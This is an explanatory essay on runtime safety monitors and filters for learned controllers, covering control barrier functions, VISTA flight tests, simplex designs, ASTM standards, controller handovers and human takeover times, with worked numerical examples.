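The mistake in the deceleration matters more at higher speeds. At 30 m/s it makes the monitor 15 metres late. A monitor that checks only ten times a second also needs a larger margin, because at 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres between checks.

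Correct settings can become wrong when conditions change. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 metres to stop. Engineers could have the monitor always assume 3 m/s², but on dry roads it would then take control 27 metres earlier than necessary.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter can make a smaller correction than a full handover. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a controller that acts in steps, the filter accepts an action only if

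h(next state) ≥ (1 - c) × h(present state),

where c is a setting between 0 and 1. The value of h can then shrink by at most the share c at each step, so it never falls below zero. If an action fails this condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes.

Suppose the reactor must stay within 4 degrees of its target. Above the target, h = 4 - x, where x is the deviation in degrees. At x = 3, h is 1, and with c = 0.2 the next h must be at least 0.8, so the next deviation must not exceed 3.2 degrees. If the learned controller's action is 0, the deviation would rise to 3.6 degrees, so the filter changes the action to -0.4. A controller that kept pushing the temperature up would bring the reactor ever closer to the 4-degree limit but never past it. With c = 1, the filter would change the action only when the next step would otherwise cross the limit.

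The plant must be physically able to do what the filter requires. With a limit of 6 degrees, holding the reactor at the limit would take a push of 1.2 degrees, but the valve can deliver only 1. Finding a limit that the plant can always stay within is easy for the reactor but difficult for an aircraft.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this problem by starting from a backup manoeuvre, here a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Their software, Guardrails, repeats three steps during flight:

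1. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and checks that the turn finishes. This gives a value h, which is zero when the aircraft can only just recover.
3. It sends the aircraft a blend, (1 - λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command, with λ = exp(-βh).

The setting β determines how early the backup gains influence. With β = 1, the backup's share is about 5 percent at h = 3, 61 percent at h = 0.5 and 100 percent at h = 0.

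The US Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for experiments. Over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force, and Guardrails passed all 14 tests. For example, it kept the aircraft above 18,700 feet when the pilot pushed down. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of the aircraft's response.

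The aircraft also bobbed gently up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Singletary and colleagues could reduce this by giving the backup more influence, but the pilot would then have less control. The tests are strong evidence that such a filter can work on a real jet, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a human was flying.

A filter can keep a plant within its limits and still stop it from doing its job. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a wall. The filter removes the part of each command that points at the wall, which here is the whole command, so the robot stops permanently. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list such unwanted resting points among the side effects of filters, along with endless oscillation and runaway motion. These can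 occur even if the original controller is stable. They tuned the controller and the filter together, which removed unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle-avoidance problems. But an engineer who does this can no longer swap in a new controller and expect the same performance.

### Test flights with changing controllers

VISTA has also flown with learned controllers, under an older and simpler monitor. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" check more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve. He also said every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

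The Air Force tested machine-learning agents on VISTA in 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, and Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. In mock dogfights, VISTA came within 2,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team fly updated agents within hours.

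This is the best real-world evidence that engineers can change a learned controller often without first predicting its behaviour. But it comes from people involved in the programme, and the safety pilot provided part of the protection. The trips also protect the aircraft rather than the mission, so an update that made an agent lose every dogfight might never trigger one.

More recent flights have given learned controllers harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on VISTA carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. According to the Air Force Test Center, a parallel programme put another supplier's agent on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping it within user-set limits.

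*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to spacecraft, following a learned controller for a spacecraft's orientation from simulation to a test in orbit. The framework combines a filter that enforces hard limits with a "watchdog" that monitors the neural network's internal activity for signs that performance is about to decline. The watchdog can give an earlier warning, but the safety guarantee has to come from the filter.

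### Rules for aircraft and data centres

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns this design into requirements, mainly for drones. It distinguishes the bounds the aircraft must never cross from an inner threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch controllers and recover. Engineers must also identify the states in which the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it, and may use the system only in those states.

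The standard lets engineers upgrade the unverified controller after certification with minimal change to the approval. This addresses the problem of small updates because most of the evidence for approval concerns parts that stay the same. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the design to keep this from affecting safety. ASTM warns, however, that a monitor is no substitute for a well-designed main controller.

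Google DeepMind (2018) describes neural networks that choose cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes, using readings from thousands of sensors. A cloud program picks the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them again before carrying them out. Google DeepMind reported energy savings at several sites. The local check matters most when engineers change the networks, because an error in the cloud software cannot bypass it.

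### What the monitor must know

A monitor needs reliable measurements. The braking monitor cannot stop for a pedestrian who is missing from its data. If it gets the pedestrian's position from a neural network, retraining that network can change when the monitor acts. The monitor's formula is still easy to read, but how the network computes the position is hard to interpret.

Giving the monitor its own sensors helps keep a single sensor change from affecting both the monitor and the controller. At the Darmstadt factory, the limits that trigger the backup rules share a thermometer with the learned policy, so moving it could cause errors in both. ASTM requires a separate component to check that the data are plausible and consistent with each other. Such checks would catch a compass reading of 400 degrees but could miss one that is off by five. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex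 idea to perception, pairing a learned component that interprets the sensors with a simpler one that engineers can verify.

The monitor also needs a model of the plant. If the reactor's deviation actually grows by 30 percent per step rather than the modeled 20, the backup can recover only from deviations below about 3.3 degrees, and a monitor that allows deviations of up to 5 degrees acts too late. Adding a margin for this error makes the monitor safer but restricts the learned controller to smaller deviations.

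Monitors that each work correctly can still fail as a group. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, 8 metres apart, and the front car's monitor brakes for an obstacle. If the rear car brakes equally hard but half a second later, it needs a 10-metre gap to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls safety with many independent controllers a substantially harder problem, because engineers have to consider how the controllers' decisions interact.

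### Plants without an off switch

A car can often stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a power grid has to keep supplying electricity. Shutting off supply may protect the equipment, but a hospital then loses power, which is the failure the monitor should prevent. In Gartner's hypothetical example, the accident was the disconnection of whole regions.

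The backup for such a plant has to be a working controller that can run for a long time. VISTA's turn at constant altitude uses fuel and needs clear airspace, so it is only temporary, and the aircraft still has to land. A grid operator might fall back on older rules that cost more but keep generation and demand in balance. Those rules may no longer work if the operator has added solar farms and batteries for several years while the learned controller ran the grid. Engineers therefore need to retest the backup after changes to the plant, even if the backup itself hasn't changed.

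### Frequent handovers

Switching between controllers can itself cause problems. Suppose the reactor's monitor switches to the backup when the deviation exceeds 3 degrees and switches back as soon as it falls below 3. A faulty learned controller that does nothing lets a deviation of 2.6 degrees grow to 3.12. The backup lowers it to 2.74, the learned controller lets it rise to 3.29, and the monitor keeps switching between them every step or two.

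A simple fix is to return control to the learned controller only when the deviation falls below 1 degree. The backup then runs for about six steps and the learned controller for about twelve before the next handover. The temperature still swings widely, but the valve no longer jumps at almost every step. ASTM tells designers to prevent rapid switching and to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. Engineers have to check the switching as well as each controller, as in the case of the two temperature deviations that doubled when controllers alternated.

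A small change to the policy can greatly increase the number of handovers. Suppose a car's closest approach to the braking threshold on each trip is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres. The monitor then acts on about 6 trips in 1,000. If an update makes the car drive 4 metres closer to obstacles, this rises to about 67 in 1,000.

Each of those trips may still be safe, but passengers would notice the emergency braking and drivers behind might not react in time. The backup also gets eleven times as many chances to fail. With the monitor in place, engineers don't need to predict the policy's behaviour to avoid a collision, but they still need to predict it to know how well the car will drive. They can at least count handovers after an update, which may reveal a change in behaviour before they have to roll the update back.

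Some designs try to reduce unnecessary handovers. Neural Simplex pairs a neural controller with a verified backup. *Synergistic Simplex* explains that this design also passes limited information from the backup to the neural controller. This can improve performance, but engineers must make sure that faults in the neural network cannot damage the backup.

### Whether people can take over in time

The F-16s in a newer US test programme have an override switch of the kind Gartner recommends. The pilot can flip it to change between human and AI control, according to the US defence research agency DARPA (2026). But the pilot has to notice a problem and decide to act before the switch can help.

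*Learning From Drivers* cites experiments on partly automated cars in which drivers needed from about 2 to more than 40 seconds to take over, depending on the situation and the driver's state. In the braking example, the automatic monitor must start reacting 50 metres before the obstacle. A driver who takes 2 seconds must start 80 metres before it, and one who takes 40 seconds must start 840 metres before it.

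Average take-over times make drivers look more dependable than they are. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* compares mean times from 129 studies. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could take much longer than these means, and that collisions come from such outliers. The 129-study analysis also measured only how quickly drivers took over and did not assess how well they did so.

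A driver can take over quickly and still drive poorly. According to NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis's review of 51 studies links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration and less steady lane keeping. Urgent situations may cause both the quick takeovers and the worse driving, so this link doesn't prove that haste makes drivers worse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, notes that giving drivers too little time compromises safety, but giving them too much reduces their alertness.

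Human override is more realistic for slow plants. If the reactor's deviation is 2 degrees and the learned controller stops responding, the backup can still recover if it takes over after five steps, but not after six. An operator has about five minutes to intervene if each step takes a minute, but at ten steps per second the limit is half a second and only an automatic backup can help. At Yokkaichi, where operators used to set the valves by hand, a person has a reasonable chance of intervening.

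People also have to judge correctly when to intervene. The Yokkaichi operators asked several times to switch off a policy that was working well, and the remote worker in Austin wrongly told a taxi that had stopped for a school bus that the bus was not loading. Such judgements are harder when the controller is opaque, because an unusual action may be a mistake or an improvement.

ASTM's own example reverses the usual roles, with the pilot as the unverified controller and a machine as the backup. When a crash into the ground is imminent, a system on some F-16s takes control from the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control. VISTA's safety trips use both an automatic backup and a human one, in a sensible order. The automatic system stabilises the aircraft first, and the pilot takes over once there is time to think.
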